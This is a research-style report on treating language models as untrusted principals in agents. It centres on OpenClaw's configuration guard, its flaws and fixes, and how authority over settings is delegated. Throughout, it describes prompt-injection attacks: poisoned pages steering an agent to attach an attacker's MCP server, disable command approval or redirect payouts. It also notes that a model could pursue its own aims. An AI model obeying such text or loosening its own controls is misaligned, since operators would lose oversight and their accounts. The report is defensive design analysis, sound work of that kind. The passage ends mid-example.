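# Language models as untrusted principals in agents that hold their operator's privileges

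## What a principal is and what an agent stores

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. A support agent may read customers' email and refund payments, and a coding agent may edit files and run commands on its user's computer. Agents often run with their operator's privileges, so a command the model picks reaches the same files and accounts as one the operator typed. Computer security has long had terms for deciding which requests a machine should honour, but how they apply to the model is disputed. On one view, the model is an extension of the person it serves. On another, it is an untrusted principal, an actor whose statements no component takes on trust and whose every request must pass a check it cannot change. The dispute matters most for things that outlast a conversation, such as settings, schedules, memory and credentials.

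### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a program and gives it a list of tools, which are functions such as "issue a refund" or "write a file", each with a name and a description of its arguments. When the model's output contains a tool name and arguments, the program runs that function and returns the result to the model as text. Any credential the function needs, such as a payment key or mailbox token, belongs to the operator and is stored in the program, which uses it on the model's behalf.

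Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools the model gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed before executing it. In a demonstration on a mock merchant system, LangChain's normal dispatch executed a call that replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's, because the tool existed and the argument was well formed. Developers can add the missing check, and Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, so this is evidence about the toolkits' defaults and only weak evidence of how carefully companies deploy them.

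### Identity, permission and trust

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting access to certain information. Neither measures trustworthiness, which is whether a party will use its access as the grantor intended.

In agents, a principal can easily be authenticated without being authorised or trustworthy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has logged in properly but has no permission to read the personnel database. The agent does have permission, and if it runs the query, authorisation has failed even though authentication succeeded, because a genuine user gets data that the rules deny him. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems in which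 agents hand work to one another, assumes that every agent's identity is cryptographically attested. It still treats every agent's model as untrusted, since an adversary may control the output of a correctly identified agent. Similarly, the documentation of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps, includes a *Security trust model* that tells users to settle first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to consider the model last, on the assumption that someone can manipulate it.

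Checking that a message came from the owner is authentication, and a product may grant permissions based on the result. But the model also reads other input before it chooses a tool call, and the check doesn't cover that input.

Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the agent but puts the text in a web page, an email or a file that the agent will later open. The technique works because the user's request and the fetched material enter the model as one body of text, and the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from data (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026, *KAIROS*). *KAIROS* cites attacks in which text in a code repository led a coding assistant to leak private SSH keys, the files that log a user in to remote machines. Several of the attacks it lists exploited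 no software flaw and used only permissions that the agent already had. Some designers now assume that the attacker will succeed. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, assumes that the model does whatever the hostile text demands, and examines only what the surrounding software will then let it do.

### Two words with several meanings

Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. A principal need not correspond to one person. A user may have a second principal without access to his valuable files, so that he cannot damage them by accident while doing unrelated work. A committee may have a principal that no member can use alone. After a user logs in, the system labels each of his running programs with the principal's identifier and holds that principal accountable for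 whatever the programs do. The operating system therefore treats the actions of an agent launched from a person's account as that person's own.

Companies that train models use the word "principal" differently. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic uses it for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, namely Anthropic itself, operators and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable ranking, a "chain of command" that gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority. In this usage the model serves principals and is not one of them. It learns their ranking in training, as a disposition to weigh some text above other text, whereas a principal in the security sense is an entry in a record that other software enforces. To counter prompt injection, Anthropic tells Claude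 to treat instructions inside tool results as information and not as commands. If the model fails to do so, the ranking itself does not stop the resulting tool call.

Security papers also disagree about what a principal is. *Delegation Without Trust* counts the human user, each agent, the tools and the authorisation servers as principals. Hempel and colleagues use the word only for the person who issues the task.

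The meaning of "operator" also varies. For Anthropic, operators are the companies and individuals that access Claude through its API, typically to build a product for others. For Hempel and colleagues, the operator deploys the monitor and writes its policy. In OpenClaw's documentation, the operator is the person running the gateway, the long-running process that connects chat channels to models and tools. The documentation also counts anyone able to modify the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. That rule is about people, but read literally, it would also cover a model that can edit the configuration. These uses share a core meaning, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its policy, which is the useful sense for questions of authority. "Owner" is a narrower term for the authenticated person whom an agent product recognises as entitled to use its most privileged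 functions.

### Three ideas from shared computers

Much of the argument over agents borrows from engineers who had to let mutually suspicious people share one computer. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share machines, and its planning panel concluded in 1972 that the hard case was a malicious user who was already authorised to run programs. For this case, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The study required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every such attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

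Anderson used Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, to show how a system can fail the requirements for a reference monitor. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory. But to read or write a device, the program called the supervisor, which ran with that check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Anderson also stated that the scheme depends on positive identification of all users at all times. This authentication has to come from outside the reference monitor.

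Saltzer and Schroeder turned such experience into eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two of them recur often in the literature on agents. Least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage and fewer programs need auditing when something goes wrong. Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is difficult for an agent because its next call may originate in the owner's wishes or in a paragraph on a web page, and the call looks the same in either case.

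The third idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told the story in 1988, about eleven years after the event:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone running it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT.
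3. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
4. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
5. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found the license in order and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

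Every access check in this story followed its rules. Hardy rejected the idea of having the compiler screen the file names it received because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and BILL was not the only sensitive file. He blamed the fact that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its license and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and grant a specific right to it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for his debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

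An agent with its operator's credentials is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, which is why Hempel and colleagues, Mellafe Zuvic and others call an injected agent a confused deputy. The comparison is imperfect because the compiler could distinguish its outputs and lacked only a way to express the distinction, whereas a language model has to infer a text's purpose by reading it, and the text may misstate that purpose.

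### What outlasts the session

Persisted state is anything an agent writes that still has effect after the session ends or the software restarts. An example from Saltzer and Schroeder helps to sort it. To find out whether O'Hara can read file X, one must check his current permissions, but also whether he can change the rules for file X, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Control state is the part of persisted state that determines what an agent may do and who may change that.

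*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's stored files by function into instructions, memory and configuration. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, divides them into capability, identity and knowledge. This report distinguishes six kinds to address questions of authority.

Configuration is the clearest case because a changed setting affects every later operation, whoever requests it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes ten test tasks in which an add-on edits the gateway's configuration to switch off security controls. Chen and colleagues give a separate category to changes of at most four bytes, such as flipping a true-or-false value. Sandbox, approval and authentication settings are control state, unlike display preferences. Some settings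 are harder to classify. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a vulnerability in which changing one web address in a project's configuration sent all the agent's traffic, including authentication tokens, to an attacker. The address grants no permission, but it counts as control state because whoever sets it receives the credentials.

Scheduled jobs make the agent act later without a new request. Chen and colleagues classify them as configuration. If an attacker's instruction gets into a schedule, the agent repeats it at each scheduled time, long after the page that carried it is gone. A schedule determines when an agent acts, not what it may do, so a job that runs with few privileges is ordinary state, but one that runs with the owner's privileges is in effect control state because it carries authority into a session the owner did not start.

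Memory and identity files are plain text that OpenClaw loads into the model's context in later sessions. *ZoneClaw* (2026) lists among them AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md, MEMORY.md (remembered facts and commitments) and TOOLS.md (tool descriptions, account configuration and standard procedures). A bad write changes the facts or preferences the model works from in each later session, and attackers use these files to make an injection last. Where other software enforces the agent's limits, the files are not control state. *L3M* gives the example of an AGENTS.md file stating that the agent may push code to a project's main branch. The model can try to push after reading this, but the attempt fails if the agent has no such right. If an operator's only safeguard is a sentence in AGENTS.md telling the model to ask first, that sentence does serve as the control, though it is a weak one.

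Skills and plugins extend what an agent can do. An OpenClaw skill is a folder of instructions that may also contain scripts, and according to *Your Agent, Their Asset*, these scripts run directly on the host without the model inspecting them. A malicious write to a skill can therefore cause hostile code to run later with the agent's privileges. Unless something confines the scripts, skills count as control state even though they are not permission settings themselves, because a script that can write to the configuration file can change those settings.

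Credentials determine what outside services will let an agent do, so they fairly clearly count as control state. Someone who adds a more powerful credential lets the agent do more, and someone who substitutes his own can divert the agent's work to an account he controls. In OpenClaw, credentials are also hard to separate from other stored state, because the software keeps keys and tokens unencrypted in environment files and in openclaw.json, the main configuration file (*ASTELD*, 2026).

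External records sit in other people's systems, such as customer databases, repositories and payment accounts. In Mellafe Zuvic's example, the harm comes after the bad write, when the merchant's system pays out to the account now on record. Such a record does not define what the agent may do, so it is normally outside control state. It becomes part of control state when a check relies on it. If a payment guard consults a list of verified accounts and the model can add to that list, the model can approve its own requests. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from model output, even indirectly.

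Detecting a bad write to any of these is difficult, and Chen and colleagues explain why for the files that an agent may legitimately update. For a stored resource R, let L(R) be the set of legitimate operations on it and A(R) the set of operations that an attacker induces. Let π(x) be everything that a given defence can observe about an operation x, such as which principal wrote to which file and how. If some a in A(R) and some ℓ in L(R) satisfy π(a) = π(ℓ), the defence must allow both or refuse both. Chen and colleagues do not claim that every attack matches a legitimate operation in this way, and a defence that observes more, such as the content, may tell the two apart. The argument also applies only where some write is legitimate. If the agent has no legitimate reason to write to R, L(R) is empty and the defence can refuse every write without blocking a legitimate one. The parts of the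 control state that an agent ever needs to change for itself therefore determine where the model-to-operator boundary can be drawn between what the model may change and what only the operator may change.

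## The OpenClaw configuration guard and its owner-only tool

According to OpenClaw's description of its security programme, its agents can run shell commands on the host machine, read and write files, fetch web pages, schedule jobs and send messages through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and other services. For part of 2026, the model could also change OpenClaw's own settings in response to a chat message, using a tool called `gateway`, named after the long-running process it controls. The maintainers several times revised which settings the model could change, and their code, advisories and documentation record these decisions.

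### Two checks on one tool

In an unofficial copy of its source code from about 18 April 2026, the tool has six actions (OpenClaw, 2026). One restarts the gateway, one updates the software and two read settings. The other two write settings. `config.patch` merges a fragment into the existing configuration, and `config.apply` replaces all of it.

Two separate checks govern these writes. For the owner check, OpenClaw records whether the owner sent the message that starts each turn, which consists of that message and everything the agent does in response. If someone else sent it, OpenClaw withholds every tool flagged `ownerOnly`, including `gateway`.

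The settings check concerns what the model is trying to change, and it runs on every attempted write:

1. The tool fetches the current configuration.
2. It works out what the configuration would be after the proposed change.
3. It compares the two versions at each protected setting and refuses the call if any value differs.
4. It lists the settings that OpenClaw's security audit classes as dangerous, and refuses the call if the change would switch on one that was off.
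5. If the change passes, the tool sends it to the gateway, which saves it.

Comparing outcomes stops a model from evading the check by rewording the change, for instance by using a protected setting's old name, which the software still accepts.

The function that performs steps 2 to 4 receives the name of the action, the current configuration and the model's proposed text. None of these shows who started the turn or why the model made the call, so the same limits apply whether the idea came from the owner or an attacker. An owner who wants to change a protected setting has to do it without this tool. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes how the gateway accepts `config.patch` and `config.apply` from an operator's own software.

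### The same page, read for an owner and for a stranger

Suppose someone asks the agent to summarise a web page. In one version the page is harmless. In the other, an attacker has added a paragraph telling the agent to use `gateway` to connect itself to the attacker's MCP server, an outside program that supplies an agent with extra tools. There are four cases:

| Who asks | Page | Owner check | What can follow |
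|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Clean | Passes | The model has the tool but no reason to use it |
| Owner | Poisoned | Passes | The model has the tool and may obey the paragraph; only the settings check can refuse |
| Someone else | Clean | Fails | The model doesn't have the tool |
| Someone else | Poisoned | Fails | The model may obey the paragraph but has no `gateway` tool to call |

The result of the owner check depends on who is asking and is the same whether or not the page is poisoned. It is correct in all four cases, including when the owner asks for a summary of the poisoned page, because the request did come from him. But the check only establishes who asked for the summary, and the tool call that follows originates in the attacker's text. The attacker therefore doesn't need to impersonate the owner or steal a password if he can get his text onto a page that the owner will ask about.

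For the same reason, the owner check does not test whether the model is trustworthy. Even without an attacker, a model can misunderstand the owner, pass the check and change the wrong setting. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that untrusted content can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent: "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender." It advises operators to deny `gateway` and the scheduling tool `cron` by default to any agent that handles untrusted content, regardless of who is asking.

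The owner check still stops other people from asking for a settings change directly, and it prevents poisoned pages from triggering the tool in any turn that someone other than the owner starts. How much this reduces the risk depends on who uses the agent. On a personal assistant, the owner presumably starts most turns, and in those turns only the settings check can stop a poisoned page from changing the configuration.

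### When the owner check itself fails

OpenClaw has also had more familiar flaws, in which the software let unauthorized people or processes take owner-only actions. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's owner-only gateway tool access checks were incomplete* (2026) describes an early one. A logged-in non-owner could reach some owner-only gateway actions from a direct message, because enforcement relied on tool names and differed between parts of the code. Version 2026.2.19 centralized enforcement and explicitly marked `gateway`, `cron` and `whatsapp_login` as owner-only.

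Centralising the rule did not help when another part of the program supplied it with wrong information. In the software flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-32035, OpenClaw transcribed speech from a Discord voice channel and passed the text to the agent without the value `senderIsOwner`. The function that received the text treated a missing value as true. According to Mondoo, a non-owner in the voice channel could therefore reach `gateway` and `cron`. Version 2026.3.2 fixed the flaw. The maintainers had lowered its severity rating from high to medium, reasoning that OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator and does not guarantee that hostile users are protected from one another.

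Three more flaws followed in the same spring:

- A person with permission to run commands could use `/send`, which OpenClaw reserves for the owner, to stop or restart the agent's replies in a chat. The code tested for permission to run commands and never for ownership, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Non-owner command-authorized sender can change the owner-only /send session delivery policy* (2026). The fix came in 2026.3.24.
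- Heartbeats, the periodic turns that an agent runs without a new message from anyone, could inherit owner status from an earlier context and escape the sandbox. Averlon's *Heartbeat context inheritance bypasses sandbox via senderIsOwner escalation* rates this critical, with a score of 9 out of 10. The fix came in 2026.3.31.
- An operator can let anyone message an agent by entering an asterisk as the list of permitted senders. On some channels, if the operator had not named an owner separately, versions before 2026.4.21 let that asterisk decide who could use owner commands such as `/config`. GitLab's *Owner-enforced commands could accept wildcard channel senders as command owners* (2026) notes that the error did not by itself open the owner-only tools.

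None of these flaws would have existed if OpenClaw had identified the source of every turn correctly and applied its owner-only rules everywhere. That would not have helped the owner with the poisoned page, because the owner check already worked as intended in his case. To fix the voice channel, the developers had to pass on the correct value, and a default of false would have contained the mistake until they did. The poisoned page required them to limit what the model could do in a turn that the owner had properly started.

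Version 2026.3.1 had the voice-channel flaw and also let the model turn off the approval step for shell commands, which OpenClaw did not prevent until version 2026.3.28. In principle, a stranger in the voice channel could therefore have persuaded the agent to turn off that step.

### From six protected settings to a short list of permitted ones

That approval flaw, CVE-2026-41349, is the earliest documented gap in the limits on what the model could change. An operator can require a person's approval before the agent runs a shell command, and the model could silently remove that requirement with `config.patch` (VulnCheck's *Agentic Consent Bypass via config.patch* (2026)). Wiz's *CVE-2026-41349* attributes the flaw to a missing authorisation check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32321* (2026) reproduces a triage note saying that the maintainers accepted the report, wrote the fix on 27 March,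 and recorded the flaw as fixed rather than closing the report by citing their trust model. They do close reports that show only a successful prompt injection, so their acceptance of this one indicates that they already thought the model should be prevented from changing its own approval requirements.

By mid-April the settings check protected six settings, all concerning shell commands, and blocked changes that would turn on any flag the security audit listed as dangerous. The check worked as a denylist, so the model could change anything it didn't cover. None of the six settings covered the attacker's MCP server from the example above.

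GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), with the identifier GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc, lists what the check had missed. A prompt-injected model with the tool could change:

- the sandbox policy and the restrictions on file access
- which plugins were active and which MCP servers the agent used
- the gateway's authentication and encryption
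- the routing of hooks, through which outside events reach the agent
- the rules against requests to internal network addresses

Version 2026.4.20 extended the denylist to these settings and blocked two indirect ways to bypass it. OpenClaw lets an operator configure a sandbox for all agents or for a single agent, so protecting only the general setting would leave the per-agent settings unprotected. The extended check also covered patches that alter one entry inside a list of settings.

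The longer denylist lasted a few days before version 2026.4.23 replaced it with an allowlist. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), or GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, the configuration had gained new settings faster than the maintainers had added them to the denylist. The settings it missed included ones that affected command execution, proxies and encryption, credential forwarding, and the operator's own policy controls. The allowlist names the settings that the model may change and refuses all others. It therefore fails closed, meaning that the model cannot change a setting that nobody has considered.

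OpenClaw still described the allowlist in July. It let the model adjust how much reasoning an agent did by default, choose the model and a few related options for individual agents, decide whether an agent in a group chat answered only when mentioned, and control some details of visible replies. OpenClaw calls the reasoning and model options low-risk, but some of the permitted changes could make a later attack easier. Its documentation warns that smaller and cheaper models are more susceptible to injected instructions, and a page containing such instructions might have persuaded an agent to switch to one of these models if the operator had one available. Turning off the mention requirement would expose the agent to every message in the group, although neither change would loosen the sandbox's restrictions.

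### Why the denylist fell behind

With a denylist, the model can write to every setting that isn't on the list, so when a developer adds a setting and nobody updates the list, the model can write to the new setting too. With an allowlist, the model can write only to listed settings, so it can't write to the new one until someone adds it to the list.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the denylist starts out complete, and over the next twelve releases the developers add ten settings per release, three of them sensitive. The maintainers are careful and add each of the 36 sensitive settings to the denylist with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. On average they still miss 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 settings. The chance that they miss none is 0.95 to the power of 36, or about 16 per cent. An attacker may need only one missed setting, and the chance that the model can change at least one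 is about 84 per cent.

If nobody updates an allowlist, all 120 new settings stay closed to the model, including the 84 harmless ones. Somebody has to notice and add any that the agent has a legitimate use for. Leaving one out is inconvenient, but the mistake is usually discovered because a user sees a refusal, whereas a gap in a denylist produces no symptom in ordinary use. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same argument in 1975 for fail-safe defaults, another of their eight principles, which says that access decisions should rest on permission rather than exclusion.

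The real case fits the pattern, although it can't confirm the invented numbers. VulnCheck's *Unsafe Config Mutation via Gateway Tool Denylist Bypass* (2026) classes the flaw that led to release 2026.4.23 as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. The same person, credited as zsx, reported both that flaw and the one that led to 2026.4.20. With an allowlist, the model gains access to a setting only when somebody adds it, so maintainers have to judge only a short list of deliberately chosen settings. A maintainer can still permit a setting whose effects he has misjudged.

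### Two severity ratings and two attackers

The April advisories describe nearly the same weakness, but the GitHub Advisory Database rates GHSA-7jm2 as medium and GHSA-cwj3 as high. These scores do not support the conclusion that the maintainers came to take the model more seriously as a threat within a few days.

Both ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from 0 to 10 from a series of judgements called a vector. GHSA-7jm2 has a score of 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. GHSA-cwj3 has a CVSS 3.1 vector, which works out to 8.8. The two scores are not directly comparable because the versions use different categories and formulas.

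Two entries in each vector indicate which attacker the scorer had in mind. GHSA-7jm2 requires passive participation by a user but no privileges, which fits an outsider with no account on the system who plants text on a page and waits for the owner to have the agent read it. GHSA-cwj3 requires low privileges and no user participation, which fits the model itself, or whoever already controls it, because the model has the tool and needs no further help. This reading is an inference, since vectors do not specify an attacker, but it agrees with the text of GHSA-cwj3, which refers to a "prompt-injected or otherwise compromised model".

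VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers, scored both flaws under both versions, so the scores can be compared fairly. VulnCheck's *Gateway Config Mutation Guard Bypass via Agent Tool Access* (2026) gives GHSA-7jm2 6.0 under version 4.0 and 7.1 under version 3.1. VulnCheck gives GHSA-cwj3 7.7 and 8.8, which is 1.7 points higher under each version. Both flaws count as high under version 3.1. VulnCheck's entries on how an attacker gets in are the same for both flaws, including low privileges and no user participation. The flaws differ only in estimated damage, with GHSA-cwj3 rated highest for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and GHSA-7jm2 for integrity alone. This suggests that the later flaw scored higher because the settings it exposed could do more harm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose assessments accompany both records, likewise judged the technical impact partial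 for GHSA-7jm2 and total for GHSA-cwj3. It recorded no exploitation of either.

According to GHSA-7jm2, the flaw is rated medium because it bypasses a guard between model and operator but does not let an unauthenticated stranger take over the gateway remotely. In GHSA-cwj3, only the owner can reach the tool, which would normally make the flaw less severe, since an attacker would first have to become the owner. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, the rating stays high because "the model/agent is not a trusted principal under OpenClaw's security model", and because the settings check is the explicit boundary between model and operator for saved configuration.

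The statement rules out treating the model as simply an extension of the owner. If it were one, there would be little to report when it changed the owner's settings during the owner's turn. The statement is a design assumption, not a measurement of how often models misbehave, and it applies to one boundary. OpenClaw otherwise gives the model a great deal of freedom, and by default lets it run shell commands without approval.

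### The delegation tool

By September 2026, OpenClaw had removed configuration writes from the `gateway` tool. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* states that the tool can read settings and start an update the owner has requested, but cannot write settings or restart the gateway on its own. The tool remains owner-only because settings can contain secrets and an update changes the installed software. In a later edition of that document, the tool can again restart the gateway and can also permanently delete old rollback copies, in each case only when the owner explicitly requests it or on a schedule set by the operator. It still cannot write settings.

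An agent that wants to change a setting now has to ask for it through another tool, called `openclaw`. In its documentation of the setup agent, OpenClaw describes roughly this procedure:

1. The agent submits its request through the `openclaw` tool.
2. A built-in setup agent, which also runs on a language model, translates the request into a typed operation. This is one of a fixed set of actions with defined fields, such as giving a named setting a new value, creating an agent or installing a plugin. The setup agent can act only through these operations.
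3. The host software looks up the permission policy of the run that made the request.
4. If the run is restricted, a person must approve the exact change. If the run has Full Access, the host by default applies any permitted change without asking.
5. The host confirms that the run is still active and still has its authority, validates the new configuration, saves it and adds an entry to an audit log.

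The models propose a change, and other software approves or rejects it. A typed operation also gives a reviewer a specific setting and its new value to judge.

To approve a request in OpenClaw, a person has to press a button or send an `/approve` command with the request's number. Typing "yes" in the chat where the agent made the request does not authorise anything. Only a current owner can approve a request, unless the channel has its own rules about approvers. A request expires after ten minutes, and stopping the run cancels it. OpenClaw also has an emergency mode for when the normal agent is broken. This mode accepts only exact commands in a direct message from the owner and involves no model, so that a compromised agent cannot be used to edit the configuration.

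The outcome then depends on which policy applies. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* lists four modes, from `read-only` to `full`. In `full`, the agent has unrestricted access to files and nobody reviews its commands. Selecting `full` requires administrator rights, but the September documentation also includes a "Default (Full Access)", in which a run has full access without anyone having selected it for the session.

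In a restricted run, an owner who asked for a summary of the poisoned page sees a request to connect the agent to an unfamiliar MCP server, and has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong. In a run with Full Access, no such request appears. The host checks that the run has the necessary authority, which it does because the session's policy grants it regardless of the page. If the operation is permitted, the change goes through. The April allowlist would have blocked the change in both runs.

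The redesign is therefore stricter than the allowlist in one respect, since a restricted run can no longer change even a minor setting without a person's consent. It is probably looser for runs with Full Access. The restrictions OpenClaw describes mostly concern kinds of operation. For example, an agent cannot start an interactive setup wizard through delegation, and plugins from outside OpenClaw's own catalogue need a separate acknowledgement. OpenClaw also states that an explicit choice of Full Access can authorise changes that let code run on the host, even where the operator has denied the agent direct tools for running code.

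Operators can override the default for all agents or for one with `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges`. The value `false` requires a person's approval even under Full Access, and `true` gives the agent standing authority to administer the software. This setting is control state because it determines who controls the other settings. An agent cannot widen that authority by itself. The operator must make the change directly, or a person must approve that exact change.

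## The case for giving the model no authority over controls

When OpenClaw's maintainers declined to treat the model as a trusted principal, they were making a rule for one product. The argument for such a rule is general and has four steps:

1. The model reads text that its operator did not write.
2. That text can determine what the model requests.
3. A control that the model can change gives no protection once such text has misled the model.
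4. Something other than the model must therefore decide control state.

The first premise holds because an agent that answers email or summarises web pages has to read text written by strangers. An operator who limited the agent to his own text would lose most of its uses.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, bears on the second premise by comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the database behind the form would run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next fragment of text from everything it has received, and marking some of that text as data makes an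 attack harder but not impossible. The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The premise requires only that hostile text sometimes succeeds.

OpenClaw's approval step for shell commands illustrates the third premise. When the model could remove that step with `config.patch`, a poisoned page had to induce two tool calls instead of one, the first to turn off approval and the second to run the command. The step was an obstacle to a model that made a single mistake, but not to one following an attacker's instructions.

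The fourth step excludes more than the model itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work, treats all natural-language instructions as data, including the user's own, and derives authorisation only from signed session records that other software holds. OpenClaw similarly does not accept a typed "yes" as approval. A second model is a doubtful substitute. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a person cannot approve his own request, but agents can approve theirs by routing them through each other. In *L3M*, one model proposes a risky call and another judges it. If they find no safer way to do the work, a person decides. The second model has no tools, so it can't carry out the call itself, but hostile text in the proposal might still mislead it.

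### What the rival positions deny

Some people think an owner's agent should simply have the owner's authority. They mostly reject the second premise, at least for good models, which they expect to resist hostile text reliably enough to be treated like a competent assistant. An owner could also accept all four steps and still say he has the right to give up his own controls. The argument doesn't refute this position, because it shows what a control is worth once the model goes wrong, not how much protection anyone should want.

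Others would give the agent its own identity with limited rights. They accept the first two premises but dispute the third, because a misled model with few rights can do only limited harm, even if it can adjust some of its own settings. If a model can lower its spending limit but not raise it, the limit still protects the owner's money whatever the model has read. The third premise is therefore easiest to defend if it covers only changes that loosen a control. The two positions then overlap a good deal, but they still differ over how much an agent should be able to change within limits that someone else has set.

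### Manipulation, error and a model's own aims

None of the four steps refers to the model's goals. The first two describe manipulation, but the conclusion also follows from the broader premise that the model may request something its operator would refuse. A model may switch off the sandbox because it misunderstood the owner, because it followed instructions on a web page, or because it is pursuing a goal of its own. The tool call can be identical in each case, and a check based only on the call, the policy and the record of earlier calls will then produce the same result.

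People who disagree about whether models have aims can therefore agree about where to put the check. A mistaken model doesn't look for gaps in the policy, whereas an attacker may, and so might a model trying to get around a refusal. Gaps are more dangerous when someone or something is looking for them, but that is no reason to let the model edit the policy.

### No persisted state, or only no control state

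The strong version of the position forbids the model to write to any persisted state, while the weaker version forbids only writes to control state. The four steps support the weaker version, since the third premise is about controls. The strong version needs a further premise, that any persisted state can become a control or do comparable harm. That premise holds for a skill whose scripts run unconfined, but not for a note about which restaurants the owner likes. The strong version would also stop an agent from saving a draft or remembering a preference, so it suits few agents beyond those that only look things up.

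*L3M*, which researchers at Amazon built, puts the weaker version into practice. It stores each agent's state in Git, a system that records successive versions of files, and gives different parties the right to write to different branches:

- The agent writes its own work, its programs, and its copy of the instructions, personality and memory files that open its prompt.
- A parent agent or a human writes its grant, which sets out its permissions and budget. The agent can't edit the grant or open the directory that holds it.
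- Only a human can publish changes to the shared originals of the prompt files, from which other agents take their copies.

A poisoned page could lead an agent to save hostile text in its own prompt files, but the agent's permissions would stay the same. In *L3M*, the agent can edit Makefiles, which list commands for building software, but a human has to approve the file before it takes effect. The approval is a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents, so any later edit cancels it.

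*L3M* also keeps a journal from which it can restore edited files, and it lets agents make these edits without review. This gives the operator some of the strong version's protection without blocking all writes. But the journal can't undo a message or web request that has already left the machine.

### What enforcement outside the model requires

*Delegation Without Trust* turns the argument into a test. A system passes only if an attacker who controls all of the model's output cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to the agent. The paper derives eight requirements from this test, including short-lived credentials, prompt revocation and an audit record. It calls one of them, model-independent enforcement, "load-bearing". This requirement means that infrastructure, not the model, makes every authorisation decision.

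The paper then examines the defaults of three toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorisation rules for MCP, the protocol through which agents connect to outside tools. Its evidence comes from running a scripted agent in LangGraph, reading the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysing MCP's specification. The three toolkits met none of the eight requirements, though none is presented as an authorisation system. MCP met one fully and five partly, including model-independent enforcement. The finding on LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate reading of its code, and both concern only the defaults.

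The paper's own remedy is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks each tool call against a signed token. The broker stopped all four kinds of attack in the paper's threat model, resisted 11 attacks on its design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

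These results mostly follow from the design, because a broker that permits only delegated actions will confine a sub-agent to those actions. They show that a small program can enforce this rule in about 2.6 microseconds per decision, but not that people can specify the right delegation. The tests used no live model. The broker also relies on each agent's software being identified correctly. In one test, a stolen token worked because the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

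A system can pass the test and still fail its owner, because the test covers only actions that exceed the agent's authority. For example, an agent permitted to make payments may still pay the wrong person.

### One payment, from proposal to refusal

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, address this problem by checking where the details of a call came from. Suppose an owner asks a banking agent to pay a bill. The agent reads his transaction history, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send money to another account, and the model obeys:

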